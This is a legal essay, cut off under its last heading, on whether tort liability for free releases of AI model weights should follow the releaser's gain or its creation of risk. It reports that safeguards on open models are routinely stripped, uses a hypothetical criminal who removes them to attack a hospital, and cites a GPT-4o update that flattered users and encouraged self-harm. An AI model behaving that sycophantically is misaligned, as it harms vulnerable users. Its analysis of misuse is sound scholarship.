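# Liability for AI model weights released without profit: does it follow gain or the creation of risk?

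## Free model weights and the two grounds of liability

Tort law decides who pays when one person injures another and no contract settles the matter. In most cases the injurer pays only if they were at fault. Two of the most influential justifications for making an injurer pay without fault, especially in France, are that the injurer stood to gain from the risky activity and that the injurer created the risk. A railway company both stands to gain and creates the risk, so a court seldom has to choose between the two justifications. The choice matters much more when someone publishes a capable artificial intelligence (AI) model online, earning nothing from it, and a stranger uses it to commit a crime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, calls it unclear who should be held responsible for the harm when people modify such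 models for harmful purposes.

### What publishing weights does

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it has learned in training, and they determine how it turns a question or an image into an answer. A large model has billions of them. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) compares a model's code to the blueprint of a building and its weights to the furniture, which dictates how people use the rooms. Producing the weights of a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the weights, and computers powerful enough to load them, can run the model and change it.

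Developers of closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model. Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1, put the weights online. A free release means publishing weights for anyone to download without payment, and the releaser is the person or organization that decides to publish them.

Many free releases include the weights but not the training data, and often not the code. For this reason, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, think "open source" usually overstates how open these models are. Licences also vary. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate separate terms, and it forbids certain uses. By contrast, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss model whose makers released the weights and code under the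 permissive Apache 2.0 licence and trained it only on public data. For liability, publishing the weights is the decisive step because it lets strangers run and alter the model.

Anyone who releases model weights loses three kinds of control, one of which is the ability to recall the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can take a file down, which stops many casual users, but copies already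 downloaded keep working.

The releaser also gives up monitoring. A company that serves a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for abuse and close accounts. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, write that developers who publish weights can no longer observe how people deploy the model, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. Z.AI, a Chinese company that co-wrote the framework, publishes weights itself, so it is admitting a limit of its own practice.

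A developer who releases weights also loses lasting control over the model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters around them, but anyone who holds the weights can remove both. Casper and colleagues report that people have already altered thousands of open text models to remove their safeguards. Users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model to an innocent task. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a correction but cannot make anyone install it. Licence terms are a poor substitute for this control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly prohibited it.

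The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that users can trivially disable safeguards on open models, but finds the safeguards still useful against accidents and unsophisticated wrongdoers. Tse and colleagues point out that running and adapting the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the danger from these models comes mostly from well-resourced actors.

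A releaser can therefore take most precautions against misuse only before publication, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, testing the model, or letting outside auditors examine it. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to offer restricted access first and to publish the weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient period. It also notes that a developer whose weights leak is equally unable to shut down what others build with them. But that developer did not decide to publish, so a claim against it would have to rest on something else, such as poor security.

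Despite these losses of control, free release has real benefits, most of which go to people other than the releaser. Researchers without large budgets can study a model they could never have trained. A clinic can run it on its own machines and keep patients' data in the building. Speakers of minority languages can adapt it to their needs when no company finds that worth doing. Economists call a benefit external when the person who produces it is not paid for it. External benefits complicate any rule that ties liability to gain, because the people who gain from a free release may not be the ones who decided to take the risk.

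### Three meanings of "no profit"

"Made no profit" can mean that the releaser charged nothing for the weights. Every free release meets that test by definition, including those made mainly for commercial advantage.

"Without profit" can also mean that the releaser sought no commercial advantage, which is a much stronger claim. Nobel and colleagues read Meta's release of Llama as a business strategy in which outside developers build tools around the free model and help make it an industry standard, rivals who charge for access lose ground, and Meta's openness helps it recruit researchers. Other companies give away the weights and charge for cloud computing, hosting, or expertise in adapting the model. Charging nothing for the weights is therefore weak evidence that the releaser sought no commercial advantage.

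The third possible meaning is legal status. A charity or other non-profit body may earn money, but it may not distribute the surplus to owners. This status doesn't determine who benefits from a particular release. Nobel and colleagues give the example of the PyTorch Foundation and the Agentic AI Foundation, both under the non-profit Linux Foundation. Meta donated the software behind the first, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Block helped start the second with their contributions. Nobel and colleagues observe that AI companies often design a project and its governance before placing it in a foundation to broaden its adoption and legitimacy. A private individual has no non-profit status, even if they release weights for selfless reasons.

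### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a message must pay damages, because a careful driver would have been watching the road. A careful driver owes nothing if the cyclist swerved without warning. Someone suing over released weights would argue that a reasonable person in the releaser's position would have tested the model further or kept the weights back.

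Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if they took reasonable care. For example, a contractor who blasts rock for a new road must pay if a stone goes through a neighbour's roof, even if they followed every precaution. Legal systems differ widely in how far they extend strict liability. *Strict Liability*, an entry in the Max Planck encyclopaedia of European private law, says that French law gives it a broad scope and English law is far more reluctant. The entry also gives a reason for restricting it, which is that liability for fault is sufficient where due care is essentially enough to protect other people. The argument for strict liability is therefore stronger where a serious danger remains despite careful conduct. This may be true of model weights, because even a careful releaser can do little once the file is out.

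Product liability rules make commercial makers and suppliers answer for defective products. If the handle of a new kettle snaps and the water scalds a guest, the guest has to show that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the burn, but not that anyone at the factory was careless. These rules make the defendant's commercial position a condition of liability in its own right. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

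One accident can support claims on more than one of these grounds. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report by an expert group that the European Commission set up, recommends keeping all three side by side. In its example, a defect causes a self-driving car to crash. If the law holds the car's operator strictly liable, the operator pays the victim and then recovers some or all of the money from the manufacturer.

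A releaser of free weights may escape liability altogether. According to Nobel and colleagues, the releaser has three defences. It has typically supplied the file "as is", under a licence that disclaims liability. It can argue that a stranger's later acts broke the chain of legal causation, and that nobody could build an unremovable safeguard into something designed to be modified. Nobel and colleagues conclude that the most irreversible form of openness may carry the least legal risk. Courts may yet reject these defences, but they show why the choice of liability theory matters in practice.

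### Two theories that usually agree

The profit theory (*risque-profit* in French) holds that whoever gains from a risky activity should bear its losses, or, as Watson puts it in the *Manchester Student Law Review*, "he who takes its benefit should bear its potential burden". The French jurist Raymond Saleilles first argued for it in the 1890s with industrial accidents in mind. Who is liable under the theory depends on what counts as gain. In *Comparative Legal Reasoning in Strict Liability*, Cappelletti (2020) separates a narrow version, which counts only economic gain, from a wide one, which counts any benefit. An industrial plant falls under both. Someone who rides a horse through a park for pleasure and injures a person lying on the grass would be liable only under the wide version. Cappelletti warns that lawyers often confuse the two because "profit" and "benefit" can be interchangeable,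 especially in French and Italian.

Under the risk-creation theory, *risque créé*, whoever creates a danger should bear the resulting losses, whether or not they gain from it. In its broadest form, the theory requires only that the defendant created a risk and that the risk turned into harm. Almost any act or omission can meet that test, so narrower versions cover only certain kinds of risk. One limits liability to abnormal dangers, such as blasting, nuclear installations or toxic waste. The American scholar George Fletcher proposed limiting it to risks that the victim does not impose in return. For example, a pilot endangers the people in the houses below, who pose no comparable risk to the pilot.

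The owner of a chemical works gains from it and endangers the neighbours by running it, so the owner is liable under both theories. The theories overlap because the profit theory, as Cappelletti defines it, requires the creation of a risk as well as the pursuit of gain, and because people seldom run dangerous enterprises without expecting to profit. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies could therefore easily combine the two grounds. It proposed strict liability for the "operator", meaning the person who controls the risk of a technology and benefits from its operation. If two people fit the description, the one with more control should be liable, because benefit is often too hard to quantify. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for its legal affairs committee, likewise favours strict liability for high-risk systems, with a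 single operator responsible.

Someone who releases model weights for free may gain nothing from them. The releaser had full control over whether the file became public, but has none over the copy that does the damage. The expert group distinguished a "frontend" operator, who decides how to use the technology, from a "backend" operator, who continuously defines its features and provides essential support. A criminal who runs a downloaded model is its frontend operator. A person who only uploaded the file provides no continuing support, and so is not a backend operator either. If that person is to be liable without fault, one of the two theories must justify it on its own.

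### One file, three releasers

Suppose that in three hypothetical cases, a different releaser publishes the same file of model weights, with the same abilities and safeguards. Releaser A is a company that hopes to sell cloud services around the model, Releaser B is a charitable research institute, and Releaser C is a doctoral student. All three ran the same tests beforehand and attached the same licence.

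In each history, the same criminal downloads the file, removes the safeguards and runs the model on machines unconnected to the releaser. The criminal then uses the model to break into a hospital's network and shut down its records for a week. The hospital loses the same amount each time. The criminal is liable for the whole loss but has disappeared, so the hospital sues the releaser.

| Releaser | Charges for the file? | Seeks commercial advantage? | Has non-profit legal status? |
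|---|---|---|---|
| A, the company | No | Yes | No |
| B, the institute | No | No | Yes |
| C, the student | No | No | No |

Under the risk-creation theory, either all of A, B and C are liable or none is, because the danger came from the file and all three released the same one. The dispute would be about how much danger its publication created, which depends largely on the marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If the criminal could have done the same with last year's models, none of the three created much danger.

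The profit theory distinguishes A from B and C. A published in the hope of gain. In Cappelletti's account, the prospect of gain justifies liability, so A could not escape it by showing that the cloud business failed or that the criminal never became a customer. B and C sought no money from the release, so on the narrow version of the theory they owe the hospital nothing. On the wide version, they may owe as much as A if the institute's standing with its donors, or the student's degree, counts as a benefit.

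## The profit theory: whoever gains from a risk pays for it

Lawyers often sum up the profit theory in a Latin maxim, *ubi emolumentum, ibi onus* (where the benefit is, there is the burden). Justinian's *Institutes*, a Roman textbook of the sixth century, has a similar phrase about guardians. A former master who stood to inherit from a freed slave also had to act as guardian while that person was a child, whether or not he ever received an inheritance. In the 1890s French jurists began using the idea to decide who should pay when a machine killed a worker and nobody could prove fault.

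### French industrial accidents

Under the French Civil Code of 1804, an injured worker had to prove both that the employer was at fault and that the fault caused the injury. Saint-Jours (2007), in *L'influence du risque professionnel sur l'évolution de la responsabilité civile*, writes that victims of industrial accidents generally could not prove both. Some lawyers saw nothing wrong with that. *Le droit des accidents du travail au XIXe siecle* (1991) cites one who wrote in 1895 that an employer owes a worker only the value of the work, and another who treated the danger as part of the service the worker sold. On this view, the wage already paid for the risk. The argument does not apply to strangers such as the hospital in the case of the three releasers, which never agreed a price for the danger.

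In 1896 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, held the owners of a steam tug liable without proof of fault. The tug's engine had exploded and killed a crew member named Teffaine. His widow sued the owners, who brought the engine's maker into the case, as Feldman recounts in *Guissez, Cousin & Oriolle v. Teffaine*. A manufacturing defect had caused the explosion, so the owners had arguably done nothing wrong. According to Wester-Ouisse, Taylor and Fairgrieve (2018), in *Risk and French Private Law*, the court based its decision on an article of the Civil Code about harm caused by things under a person's control. The owners could not escape liability by proving that the maker was at fault or that the defect was hidden. Although they ran the tug as a business, the court held them liable because they controlled the engine, not because they earned money from it.

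The following year Raymond Saleilles and Louis Josserand each published a defence of liability for risk. *Etienne, Louis Josserand (1868-1941)*, a biographical article, credits Saleilles with championing the idea for accidents at work and Josserand with extending it to harm done by things. Josserand thought that more and more accidents were "anonymous", meaning that nobody could trace them to a human fault, and that the growth of insurance had made wider liability bearable.

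Josserand also wanted drivers to be liable without fault to passengers they carried for free, a position French courts accepted only in 1968. Someone who gives a friend a lift earns nothing from it, so economic gain cannot explain this liability. Josserand based liability on the risk that the keeper of a thing creates, which is the rival theory. The two theories developed in the same years and in response to the same accidents, which may be one reason lawyers still find them hard to separate.

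Parliament took almost two decades to act on accidents at work. Martin Nadaud, a deputy from a working-class background who had suffered several such accidents, introduced the first bill in 1880. In 1889 the Senate refused to write occupational risk into the Civil Code. The eventual compromise was a special law that compensated workers without proof of fault, but only for a fixed part of their lost wages.

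The *Loi du 9 avril 1898*, as printed in the Bulletin de l'Inspection du travail, covered building sites, factories, transport, mines, and any undertaking that made or used explosives or ran a machine not powered by people or animals. The head of the enterprise had to pay compensation if an injury kept the worker off work for more than four days. A worker who could never work again received two thirds of their annual wage. A surviving spouse received a fifth of the dead worker's wage for life.

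The employer's gain helps to explain why the law made the head of the enterprise pay. But a victim did not have to prove any gain, and compensation depended on wages, so a mine that was losing money owed as much as a profitable one. The procedural rules also provide for accidents in state enterprises. *Loi sur les accidents du travail et l'objectivation du risque* reads the law as resting on the risk inherent in material working conditions, which makes "work" itself the party truly responsible. So although lawyers associate the statute with the profit theory, it largely works without measuring profit.

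### Businesses that cannot cover the harm they do

Sixteen years before the Teffaine decision, Lord Justice Bramwell had reasoned much more directly from profit in the English case *Powell v Fall* (1880). A man drove a steam traction engine along a public road with reasonable care, and its sparks set fire to a neighbour's hay. The driver conceded that he was liable at common law but argued that a statute protected him. The Court of Appeal held that it did not. Bramwell added that the victim should not bear the loss, whether or not the machine was profitable. If the owner's reward from a dangerous machine would not pay for the damage, the machine was bad for the public and "ought to be suppressed". If it was profitable, the owner could afford to compensate the victim.

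The much larger railway business fared better than the owner of the traction engine. Wilde's *Railway Sparks* describes how railway interests in Parliament blocked attempts to enact a far more onerous strict liability for sparks.

Bramwell's test compares the owner's reward with the damage. This makes sense for a haulier, because what customers pay roughly reflects what the engine is worth to them. But a free release brings in no money, so a court applying the test literally would condemn it for any damage, however many clinics and researchers relied on the model. Bramwell was not thinking about gifts, and to cover them his test would have to count benefits to people other than the owner.

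Pietro Trimarchi, an Italian jurist, built a general theory of business risk in *Rischio e responsabilità oggettiva* (1961). Mario Barcellona, writing in Bellantuono and Izzo's *Il contributo di Pietro Trimarchi all'analisi economica del diritto* (2022), credits him with separating everyday activities from business ones and with justifying strict liability as a way to make an activity bear its social costs. Social costs are all the costs an activity causes, including those that fall on outsiders. *Los criterios de imputación de la responsabilidad* describes the result as a binary system, with one general rule for liability with fault and another for liability without it.

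A cyclist riding to the shops who knocks over a pedestrian would be liable only if at fault. Strict liability suits a bus company better, because it can expect a certain number of collisions a year and budget for them, as it does for fuel and tyres. A, the company that hopes to sell cloud services, looks like a business under this division, and C, the doctoral student, does not. B, the charitable institute, is harder to place because it may have staff, a budget and a regular programme of releases, and still sell nothing. Trimarchi's compatriot Marco Comporti avoided this difficulty by basing strict liability on exposure to danger rather than on running a business.

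### Fairness, capacity and accounting

Jurists who favour the profit theory rely on three arguments, often without distinguishing them. Free release affects each one differently, so this section treats them separately.

The fairness argument is that whoever takes the gains of an activity should also bear its losses. If A keeps the revenue when its release goes well, and the hospital pays when it goes badly, A is in effect gambling with the hospital's money. This is a good reason to charge A, but a weaker reason to charge A the full loss, since A may have earned very little and still owe millions.

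The fairness argument mostly fails when there are no sales, because B and C keep no money that could offset the hospital's loss. It might even apply to other people. Suppose the hospital and thousands of other organizations had been using the same free model to summarise patients' notes. They all gained from the release, while C gained nothing. If people who gain must share the losses, the users should contribute too, perhaps through a public fund.

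The capacity argument is about who can spread the loss. Saint-Jours explains that after the 1898 law, French employers quickly bought insurance and built the premiums into their cost price. A foundry's customers then each paid slightly more, and an injured worker's family no longer bore a ruinous loss alone. At first, insurers contested claims on dubious grounds, and in 1905 Parliament had to let victims sue them directly.

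The 1898 law also set up a special guarantee fund to cover pensions for death and permanent disability when employers could not pay. A surcharge on the business tax of the industries concerned and a levy on mines financed the fund, so even this protection depended on commerce.

A releaser that sells nothing can't recover the cost of liability by raising prices. Although its file is free, A can recover the cost through its cloud services. B could buy insurance, if an insurer would cover the risk, and ask its donors for the premium. C can do very little. A releaser's ability to pay also need not match its gain. A billionaire who publishes weights as a gift could easily bear the loss, while a start-up that hopes to grow rich from its release may be unable to pay anything. At most, the argument justifies making people who have money or insurance pay.

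The accounting argument is that an activity's accounts should include its full cost, including harm to outsiders. Suppose customers pay a haulier £100 a week, which is what the service is worth to them. Running the engine costs £80, and its sparks burn £30 worth of hay. If the farmers bear that loss, the haulier makes £20 and carries on, although the haulier, customers and farmers together are £10 worse off. If the haulier must pay for the hay, the business loses £10 a week and closes, unless it can stop the sparks for less than £20 a week.

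The historian Morton Horwitz argued that nineteenth-century American courts, by adopting the negligence rule, gave industry a hidden subsidy of this kind at the expense of farmers and workers. Witt and Tani, in *Liability for Unintentional Harms*, set out the replies. Some historians deny that the courts favoured industry. Others point out that injured people had brought very few claims before the negligence rule, so the rule may have widened liability. This dispute is about what the courts did and why, so it does not affect the calculation for the haulier's engine.

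Of the three arguments, only the accounting argument still applies when there are no sales, since the week without records costs the hospital just as much if the file was free. But without a price, the benefits to users don't appear in B's accounts. Suppose B spends $5,000 to publish the weights, users gain $60,000 worth of help from them, and criminals do $30,000 worth of damage. The release leaves everyone together $25,000 better off, but if B must pay for the damage, it loses $35,000 and has no revenue to offset the loss.

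Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a similar reason for governing AI models mainly through negligence, which he considers more sensitive to external benefits. A court that asks whether B acted reasonably can take the users' $60,000 into account. This is a serious objection to strict liability for free releases, but it doesn't explain why the hospital should pay for the users' gains. Governments can support a useful activity and still compensate the people it harms. When the US Congress shielded vaccine makers from lawsuits over bad reactions to childhood vaccines, it also set up a fund for the people injured.

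Without sales, the accounting argument has little to do with profit, because it applies to anyone whose activity imposes a cost on others, whether or not they gain from it. For B and C, then, the best remaining argument for the profit theory supports the rival theory that liability follows the creation of risk.

### What role gain plays in liability

"Whoever gains should pay" can be a claim about who escapes liability, who incurs it, or how much they owe. A lawyer can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Below, "gain" means only economic gain.

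Gain may be a necessary condition, so that nobody is liable without fault unless they gained or hoped to gain. This frees B and C from liability without fault. It doesn't by itself make A liable, because the hospital must still prove whatever else the rule requires. Cappelletti's definition of the profit theory treats gain as a necessary condition, since it requires both risk and gain.

Gain may instead be sufficient for liability, in which case A has to pay. B and C do not have to pay on this ground, though a court might hold them liable on another. The rule also covers people who had no say in the decision to publish. Suppose a hosting site earned advertising revenue from the page where the criminal found the file, and a cloud firm rented out the machines on which the criminal ran it. Both made money from the weights, so both are liable under this rule, even if C released them.

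Taken literally, this rule would make too many people liable. The consultants who restored the hospital's records also made money from the attack, but nobody thinks they should pay for the damage. The rule therefore needs a limit, such as the control that the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies required of an operator. With that limit, gain alone no longer makes someone liable, and control decides many of the cases.

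Finally, gain may cap liability, so that the defendant owes the victim's loss or its own gain, whichever is smaller. Suppose the hospital lost $5 million and the release earned A $400,000 in cloud profit. A owes $400,000, and the hospital bears the other $4.6 million unless someone else is liable. If the cloud business had made no profit, A would owe nothing under this rule, but it could still be liable if gain were only a condition of liability, because the hope of gain is enough to meet that condition.

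| Role of gain | A, the company | B, the institute, and C, the student | Hosting site and cloud firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary condition | Liable if the other conditions hold | Not liable | Liable if the other conditions hold |
| Sufficient condition | Liable | Not liable on this ground | Liable |
| Measure of the sum | At most $400,000 | Nothing | At most what each earned from the weights |

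History gives little support for measuring liability by gain. The French law of 1898 based compensation on wages, and Bramwell wanted the engine's owner to pay for the hay even if the damage exceeded the engine's earnings. Capping liability at the gain would also defeat the accounting argument, because the most harmful activities would leave most of their costs with the victims.

### Do people who benefit from harm owe compensation?

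The idea that gain alone can create a duty has attracted more interest in philosophy than in tort law, especially among writers on climate change. Many of the people whose emissions warmed the planet are dead, and many did not know they were causing harm. Some philosophers therefore place the duty on the people who now benefit from industrialization, which they call the beneficiary-pays principle.

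In *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, Barry and Kirby defend a version of the principle under which someone who innocently benefits from a serious wrong may owe something to its victims, at least when the victims cannot get compensation from the wrongdoer. The hospital meets that condition because the criminal has disappeared. One rationale compares the benefit to a mistaken payment. If a bank credits the wrong account, the account holder must return the money despite having done nothing wrong. The comparison also suggests a limit, since the account holder need only return what they received. Barry and Kirby similarly suggest that people alive today might have to give up only benefits that they themselves enjoy. Under this principle, then, gain is enough to create a duty and also limits how much is owed.

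However, the principle covers gains from a wrong, not gains from a risky activity. Duus-Otterstrom (2024), in *Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits*, illustrates this with three competing café owners, Betty, Clare and Dave. Andrew wants to impress Clare, so he spreads a false rumour that Betty's café has rats, and Betty's customers move to Clare's. Dave's café also does well, but only because lightning has made a tree outside it unusually beautiful. Duus-Otterstrom argues that once Clare learns the truth, she has a reason, which Dave lacks, to give up her extra income.

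A's cloud revenue comes from lawful customers who would have signed up even if the attack had never happened, so A is more like Dave than Clare. The firm that rented machines to the criminal is closer to Clare, because part of its income came from the wrong itself. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, it should give up the rental fee, which might be a few hundred dollars. The principle therefore gives the hospital a small claim against a bystander and probably none against A, the defendant that the profit theory was meant to hold liable.

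The debate does help clarify what counts as a gain. A might object that the release cost it money, because it would have earned more by keeping the weights secret and charging for access. Barry and Kirby discuss a similar claim by some white-owned businesses in South Africa that they would have done better without apartheid. Barry and Kirby think such businesses may still owe something for the profits they made under it, because a person can benefit by receiving something good even if another course of events would have brought them more. By the same reasoning, A's revenue from the release is a gain even if the release was a poor commercial decision.

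Other philosophers doubt that benefiting matters at all. Huseby's *Should the beneficiaries pay?* (2015) rejects the principle both for climate change and in general. Some critics regard an innocent gain from someone else's wrong as ordinary luck, and would ask everyone who has been lucky to help the unlucky. *Backward-Looking Principles of Climate Justice* (2022) argues that making beneficiaries pay instead of polluters may not avoid the objections that prompted the change. The same could be true for model weights, because working out how much of a hosting site's income came from one harmful download may be no easier than tracing the harm to the release.

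Even defenders of the principle often rank it below the responsibility of whoever caused the harm. Barry and Kirby observe that their colleagues tend to describe cases in which that person is no longer around, which implies that he or she should otherwise pay first. The order matters here because the releaser contributed to the harm in a way that the hosting site's advertisers, for example, did not.

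The legal philosopher Tony Honoré based responsibility on what people do instead of what they receive. A book review of his *Responsibility and Fault* explains his view that intervening in the world is enough to make someone responsible for what follows, and that responsibility is different from fault. Honoré compared acting to placing a bet. People take credit when their actions turn out well, even if luck played a part, so it is fair that they also answer for bad results. If a researcher had used C's model to find a new antibiotic, C would have been proud of it. On Honoré's view, C therefore cannot disclaim responsibility for the attack on the hospital.

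This resembles the profit theory, with credit in place of money, and it applies to B and C as much as to A. But Honoré thought a duty to pay damages required something beyond responsibility for the outcome, such as fault or a special danger in the activity.

Voyiakis (2020), in *Moral Luck, Responsibility, and Systems of Tort Liability*, is wary of moving quickly from one kind of responsibility to another. He discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver may owe other people an account of what happened without owing them compensation. Voyiakis also mentions New Zealand, where a public insurance scheme covers the cost of many accidents and protects people from personal liability for them. Likewise, C might owe the hospital a full explanation of the tests C ran and their results, while someone else pays for the damage.

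The lorry driver's position is the same whether the lorry was carrying goods for sale or donations to a food bank. If Honoré is right about responsibility for outcomes, people bear it for charitable acts as well as commercial ones. His argument therefore supports a rule that ignores profit more than one that spares B and C.

### If any purpose counts as gain

Cappelletti's wide version of the profit theory already covers benefits other than money. A lawyer who wanted to hold B and C liable could extend it to any purpose that the release serves. B would then have gained by advancing its charitable mission, and C by acting on its belief that research should be open.

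If any reason for publishing a model counts as gain, the profit theory excludes almost nobody, because people rarely publish a model for no reason. It might not apply to someone who published a file by mistake, or to a developer whose weights were stolen, though even that developer had a purpose in building the model. For deliberate releases, the theory would make the same people liable as the risk-creation theory does.

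A profit theory that counted non-financial gains would also lose the arguments that made it attractive. It seems fair to charge A because A has money from the release that could go to the hospital, but C cannot hand over the satisfaction of having acted on principle, and B cannot buy insurance with its mission. A court could not use such gains to measure damages either, since there is no sensible figure for how much the release advanced B's charitable aims. The remaining ground for making B and C pay is that they chose, for reasons of their own, to expose other people to a danger, which is the ground the risk-creation theory gives.

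A narrower test could count only the benefits that a releaser personally receives, such as a degree, a job offer or a better reputation with donors. This would keep the profit theory distinct from its rival, but it would produce odd results. Suppose C publishes the weights under a false name and never tells anyone. C owes nothing because C gains nothing. Another student publishes the same file under their own name, gets a job because of it, and has to pay the hospital's entire loss. Both students created the same danger, but the one who hid their identity is better off. A defender of this test would have to justify making the hospital's compensation depend on whether the releaser got a job.

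## The risk-creation theory: whoever creates a danger answers for it

Under the risk-creation theory, the two students who published the same file are in the same position, even if one of them got a job out of it. In the 1890s, Josserand left gain out of his account of liability for things. Over the next half-century, French courts developed a rule that doesn't require the victim to prove fault or profit.

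### Things in one's keeping

The rule comes from article 1384 of the French Civil Code (now article 1242), which makes people liable for harm caused by things "in their keeping". According to mafr.fr's *Jurisprudence. Ch. Réunies, 13 février 1930, Jand'heur*, the drafters meant this phrase only to introduce the specific cases that follow it, such as collapsing buildings. The Cour de cassation applied the phrase on its own in the Teffaine case. The law of 1898 then removed workplace accidents from the article's scope, but motor traffic soon brought new cases.

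In 1925 a department store's lorry knocked down and seriously injured a girl, Lise Jand'heur, in Belfort. An appeal court refused to apply the article because a driver had been steering the lorry, so it considered the accident a human act and not the act of a thing. In 1930 the combined chambers of the Cour de cassation disagreed, holding that a keeper cannot escape liability by proving that they were not at fault or that the cause of the accident is unknown. The keeper has to prove an outside cause, such as an event nobody could have foreseen or resisted. It made no difference whether someone was operating the lorry or whether it had a defect, because the article attaches liability to keeping the thing.

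The store used its lorry for business, so the profit theory could explain this result. It can't explain some later cases that Delebecque describes in *La responsabilité du fait des choses*, in which the keepers weren't running a business. One court treated a group of minors who had been smoking together as joint keepers of the cigarettes that started a fire. Another treated a man as the keeper of his cellar ladder, which his partner had used to climb out.

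The Franck case settled who counts as a keeper. In December 1929 a thief took Dr Franck's car and fatally injured a postman with it. The combined chambers held in 1941 that the keeper is the person who has the use, direction and control of the thing. Franck had lost all three, so he was not liable. In a 2020 case, by contrast, an eleven-year-old used a gun without its owners' knowledge, and the court held that the owners were still its keepers. It reasoned that a child of that age had not acquired direction and control of the gun, and that the owners could have secured it or locked the room.

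Under this test, C, the student who released the model, is probably not liable to the hospital. The criminal, not C, had the use, direction and control of the downloaded copy. Unlike Franck, C gave the file away on purpose, but the test depends on who has control when the harm occurs. French courts would also have to accept that a computer file is a "thing" in this sense. They have applied the word to floors and glass walls, but a file is a bigger step.

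Some French jurists would make the person handling a thing the keeper of its "behaviour", while the manufacturer remains the keeper of its "structure". Delebecque reports that the Cour de cassation accepted this distinction for a bottle of fizzy water in 1975 and refused it for cigarettes in 2003. The distinction might help a patient to whom a downloaded model gave a dangerous dose, since the fault lay inside the model. It helps the hospital less, because the model did what the criminal wanted.

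French case law therefore shows that courts can apply strict liability broadly without asking about gain. But they usually test for present control, which a releaser has given up. A theory that holds the releaser liable has to be based on the earlier act of exposing other people to the danger.

Marco Comporti's *Esposizione al pericolo e responsabilità civile* (1965) argues that whoever creates a danger answers for it, in reply to Trimarchi's theory of business risk. The Italian Civil Code has special rules for businesses and for the owners of animals, vehicles and buildings, many of whom run no business. Under its article 2050, anyone who causes harm in the course of a dangerous activity must pay, unless they prove that they took all suitable measures to avoid it. B, the charitable institute, could no longer defend itself by saying that it sells nothing, but it could try to prove that its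 tests and precautions were all anyone could have done.

### Brazil's general clause

Brazil's Civil Code of 2002 states the idea in more general terms. Under the sole paragraph of article 927, people must repair harm regardless of fault when a statute requires it or when the activity they normally carry on creates, by its nature, a risk to the rights of others. German law, by contrast, confines strict liability to cases that a statute lists, as Faleiros Júnior and Oliveira explain in *Responsabilidade civil por outputs probabilísticos de inteligência artificial generativa*.

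Brazilian jurists have debated whether this clause rests on the profit theory (*risco-proveito*) or the risk-creation theory (*risco criado*). Faleiros Júnior and Oliveira report that most see a combination in which *risco criado* prevails. On that reading, liability depends on whether the activity is more dangerous than ordinary life, regardless of whether the defendant makes money from it.

Faleiros Júnior and Oliveira apply the clause to generative AI. Fault is hard to prove because a chatbot's developer cannot foresee that it will falsely accuse a particular teacher of a crime. But the developer can measure how often the chatbot invents facts. If tests show two false statements in every hundred answers, such an accusation is a predictable result of running the chatbot at scale. They conclude that the provider should be liable without fault, because the risk is typical of the activity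 and the provider is best placed to measure and reduce it.

Their examples are mostly things that go wrong in ordinary use, such as false accusations, leaked personal data and bad medical advice. They accept that deliberate misuse may shift the risk to someone else in particular cases, but leave the details open. The statistical argument also has a gap when applied to the hospital, because a releaser can test how often a model manages to break into a network but can't learn from those tests how many criminals will try.

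In another Brazilian article, published in CONPEDI's *Direito Civil Contemporâneo I* (2026), Almeida Junior and Flávio Luís de Oliveira present the two theories as complementary. They argue that whoever develops an AI system and makes it available creates a new source of risk and is in a privileged position to control and monitor it. This fits a company running a model on its own servers well. Someone who releases the weights has given up that position, so the argument for holding them liable has to rest on their choice to publish.

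The word "activity" in article 927 may protect some releasers. Faleiros Júnior and Oliveira define it as a continuous and coordinated series of acts, which excludes isolated ones. B publishes models regularly and would probably qualify. C uploaded one file and might not. The Brazilian clause drops the profit requirement but keeps part of Trimarchi's distinction between organized and casual conduct. This helps students, but it is hard to justify if the purpose is to make people answer for danger, because a single upload can be more dangerous than fifty others.

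Not everyone in Brazil thinks that AI meets the test. Divino (2024), in *Inteligência artificial, danos e responsabilidade*, agrees that AI systems behave unpredictably but argues that strict liability also requires evidence of how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. Until someone supplies that evidence, Divino would hold developers liable only for fault, except where special rules such as consumer law apply. This objection is a good reason not to treat every release of weights as dangerous, but it is a poor defence for a releaser whose own tests show that the model can break into networks.

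A proposed article 927-B would extend the Brazilian clause to activities that are not inherently dangerous but create a "special and differentiated" risk. Judges could identify such a risk from statistics, expert evidence and common experience, which victims could use to supply the evidence that Divino wants. Queiroz (2024), in *Responsabilidade civil e novas tecnologias*, considers the traditional theories of risk insufficient and proposes also requiring that the developer could have foreseen the harm, that the risk was unlawful, and that reasonable precautions could not have eliminated the risk.

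### Risks that the victim does not impose in return

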